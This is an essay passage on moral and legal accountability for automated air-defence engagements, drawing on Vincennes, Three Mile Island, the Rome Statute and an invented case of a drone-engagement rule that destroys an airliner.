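A common answer is that the person who activates a weapon is accountable for what it does. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article, bases this on weapons control status, arguing that a commander who sets weapons free for an autonomous system "owns the consequences" exactly as if people were operating the interceptors. This has a practical advantage, because commanders who know beforehand that they will be blamed have a strong reason to scrutinize the encoded rule.

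Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answers Sparrow by placing responsibility within the military, but spreads it across the whole chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. That would guarantee that someone is answerable, but would not by itself mean that the person deserves the blame. I can promise to pay for the damage a stranger's careless driving causes without becoming a careless driver. The arrangement would do more good if the person who accepted responsibility could also refuse to let the weapon into service.

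Human operators also have discretion that an automatic rule lacks. A weapons free order permits a crew to fire at an unidentified aircraft but does not require it to, so a soldier who notices something odd can wait. A system following an automatic rule fires whenever the rule's conditions are met, unless somebody intervenes. A commander who activates such a rule therefore decides more than one who sets weapons free, and needs to know more about the rule to decide well.

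Much of that knowledge may exist only ashore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule causes one wrongful engagement in every 100,000 hours of use, and that 40 ships each use it for 200 hours. Each captain runs a risk of about 0.2 per cent and will probably never see a sign of trouble. Across the fleet, the risk of at least one wrongful engagement is about 8 per cent. The office that collects reports from all 40 ships is much better placed to notice near misses and withdraw the rule. If it fails to, it would be unfair to blame only the captain whose ship happens to carry out the wrongful engagement.

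### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the human operator, who is even closer to the event. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold operators responsible when an automated system fails, even though the operators had little control over it. The term compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

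Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the plant's managers had left a recurring fault with clogged filters unrepaired, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save time and money.

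Bode and Watts write that air defence operators are "unintentionally, set up to fail", because militaries give them a small but impossibly complex role. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had a wrong label for the aircraft, no direct link to headquarters and training that discouraged doubt. An inquiry that looked only at who launched the missile would have missed most of the causes.

Operators sometimes deserve the blame they receive, however. The designers of Aegis had made altitude hard to follow on the large display, but the officer on Vincennes who passed on the false altitude report could have checked it in seconds on his own console. Whether he was in a moral crumple zone depends on how much he could have known and done, which we can't infer from his position nearest the captain.

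### Criminal law and honest mistakes

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, sets out what a prosecutor has to prove against a military commander:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the Statute covers, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
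- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to report it for investigation.

Article 28 is hard to apply to an automatic shot. A doctrine statement is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so unless some person committed one, the commander has nothing to answer for under that article. The phrase "should have known" does not help the prosecutor either, because it concerns other people's crimes and does not turn the commander's own carelessness into a war crime.

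A prosecutor would more naturally charge the commander directly. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, discusses the worry that a machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. It suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for culpability. But convicting that person would also require proof of a guilty mind. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to direct the attack at them, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates that intent. A captain who believes that an airliner is a fighter does not intend to attack civilians, even if a more careful captain would have known better.

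The law is stricter with a commander who sees the danger and ignores it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated reckless attacks on civilians as wilful. On that reading, a captain who activated a rule knowing the weapon would probably hit airliners might be guilty of a war crime. National military law can also punish ordinary carelessness. American service members, for example, can face a court-martial for dereliction of duty or negligent homicide.

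An honest mistake excuses only people with a legal right to fight. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder for their part in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, which killed 298 people. The court thought those responsible had probably meant to hit a military aircraft. But the defendants were not entitled to a soldier's immunity for acts of war, so the mistake did not excuse them.

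### What followed the real cases

After the Flight 655 shootdown, Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action and concluded that no American had been negligent. General Crist disagreed about one officer, who had passed the false altitude report to the captain without checking it, and issued him a letter of censure. The letter was "non-punitive", meaning it was a private lesson that would stay off the officer's record. Admiral Crowe objected that so much publicity made a private lesson impossible, and the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* attributes the letter to Fogarty's panel, but the official documents show that it came from Crist.

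Crowe went further and wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because it had started the fight at sea and let an airliner fly into it. Even if he was right about Iran's share of the blame, the United States could still have breached its own obligations. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Reagan administration favoured compensation as an act of compassion, without accepting blame, while some members of Congress threatened to block it. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on the merits. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim, without admitting legal liability.

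The Navy had treated the captain of USS Stark, who did not fire, much more harshly. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the admiral who led the Stark inquiry had recommended a court-martial, in keeping with the Navy's tradition that a captain answers for whatever goes wrong. The captain instead received a reprimand and retired early. The cases differed because Stark's defences had not been ready, but an officer who compared them might still conclude that wrongly holding fire would endanger his career more than wrongly shooting.

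The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft led mainly to changes in equipment, training and authority to fire. Although Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures before the loss of the F/A-18, public accounts do not appear to record a court-martial or compensation in either case. There may have been private reprimands or payments. The American pilot's family could hardly have sued, because the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars claims against the government over deaths that arise from military service.

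The Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown held the captain responsible, partly because he had been able to understand and reduce the ship's problems with equipment and training. It also concluded that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. TWZ reports that another officer replaced the captain a little more than a month after the shootdown. The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior officer said that there had been "accountability actions" for all the operators involved, and that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

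Privacy is a reasonable concern for junior sailors, but keeping the penalties secret prevents outsiders from judging whether they matched people's control over events. Information about the faulty systems had not properly reached senior officers. The public cannot tell whether the Navy punished those who failed to pass it on, or only the people on watch that night, who did not know that the IFF had failed. The Navy could have published the penalties by role without naming anyone.

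In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison over the downing of Flight 752, giving by far the longest term to the commander of the unit that fired. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial as an attempt to protect more senior officials. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have since brought a case against Iran itself at the International Court of Justice.

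### A rule that destroys an airliner

In this invented case, a navy team ashore writes a rule against slow drones. Under the rule, the ship fires automatically at any object within 15 kilometres that is approaching it at an altitude below 1,000 metres and a speed of 40 to 120 metres a second, and that sends no friendly military IFF reply. Testers find that the rule also matches airliners coming in to land. After they report this, an admiral approves the rule, but only for use at least 50 kilometres from any airport.

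The staff officer who sends the rule to the fleet describes it as "approved against drones" and puts the distance limit in an annex. A captain whose ship has been under drone attack for a week reads the message but not the annex. He activates the rule 12 kilometres from a coastal airport, under the approach to its runway. Two days later, an airliner with 150 people on board descends towards the ship. The operator sees a hostile drone symbol and a ten-second countdown and does not stop it, and everyone on the airliner is killed.

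All of these people helped to cause the deaths. The author could have excluded the approach path, the staff officer could have put the limit in the first line, and the captain or the operator could have stopped the shot. Dividing causal responsibility among them by percentage would make no sense, because any one of these actions would have saved everyone on board.

Moral blame is less evenly spread. The programmer coded the rule as specified and deserves none, unless the specification called for a more informative symbol. The staff officer and the captain deserve the most, because the staff officer obscured a limit that existed to protect airliners, and the captain knew about the airport and could read the speed range himself. The admiral had a duty to make sure such an important limit was clear to the ships. The testers found the danger and reported it, which counts in their favour. The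 author deserves some blame for overlooking airliners and for not building the limit into the rule after the testers' report. The operator had ten seconds and a misleading symbol, so punishing him would come close to treating him as Elish's crumple zone.

The navy would have good grounds to discipline the captain for using a weapon without reading its limits, and the staff officer for a dangerous message. It could reprimand the admiral for poor supervision. A war crimes conviction is very unlikely, because nobody meant to attack civilians. Command responsibility would not apply either, because no subordinate committed a war crime. Under national law, the captain might face a charge of negligent homicide or dereliction of duty.

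The state's responsibility is the clearest. Its testers knew that the rule matched airliners, and it cannot excuse itself by saying that one office failed to tell another. In peacetime, the shot would breach the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In wartime, the state's responsibility would depend mainly on whether its forces had taken all feasible precautions, and they plainly had not. The state would owe reparation to the families even if no court convicted anyone.

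Small changes to the facts would alter these judgements. If the captain had read the annex and activated the rule anyway, he would be far more culpable, and a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless. If the operator had heard the airliner's pilot on the radio and done nothing, he would no longer be a mere crumple zone. Investigators would need the following records to tell these versions apart:

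| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Rule version and edit history | Who set each limit, and whether the ship was using the approved version |
| Test reports and list of known faults | Who knew that the rule matched airliners, and when |
| Approval, fleet message and proof of receipt | What the admiral authorised and what the captain received |
| Activation log | Who switched the rule on, when, and with what settings |
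| Track data and software version | Which conditions the airliner met, and whether the measurements were right |
| Display recordings and console actions | What the operator could see and what he did |
| Voice recordings and training records | What warnings the crew heard and what it had learned to do with them |

Investigators had some of this evidence in 1988. The Navy sent the Vincennes tapes under a formal chain of custody to its weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia. Specialists from the laboratory and the Aegis programme reconstructed what operators had done at their consoles and which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled. The investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, which Fogarty had requested from Iran through diplomatic channels.

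In the hypothetical case, almost every record in the table would belong to the navy that fired the missile. That navy's government would have to decide whether to release evidence that could oblige it to pay compensation. An agreement to preserve the records and give them to an independent investigator would therefore need to be in place before any ship activated the rule.
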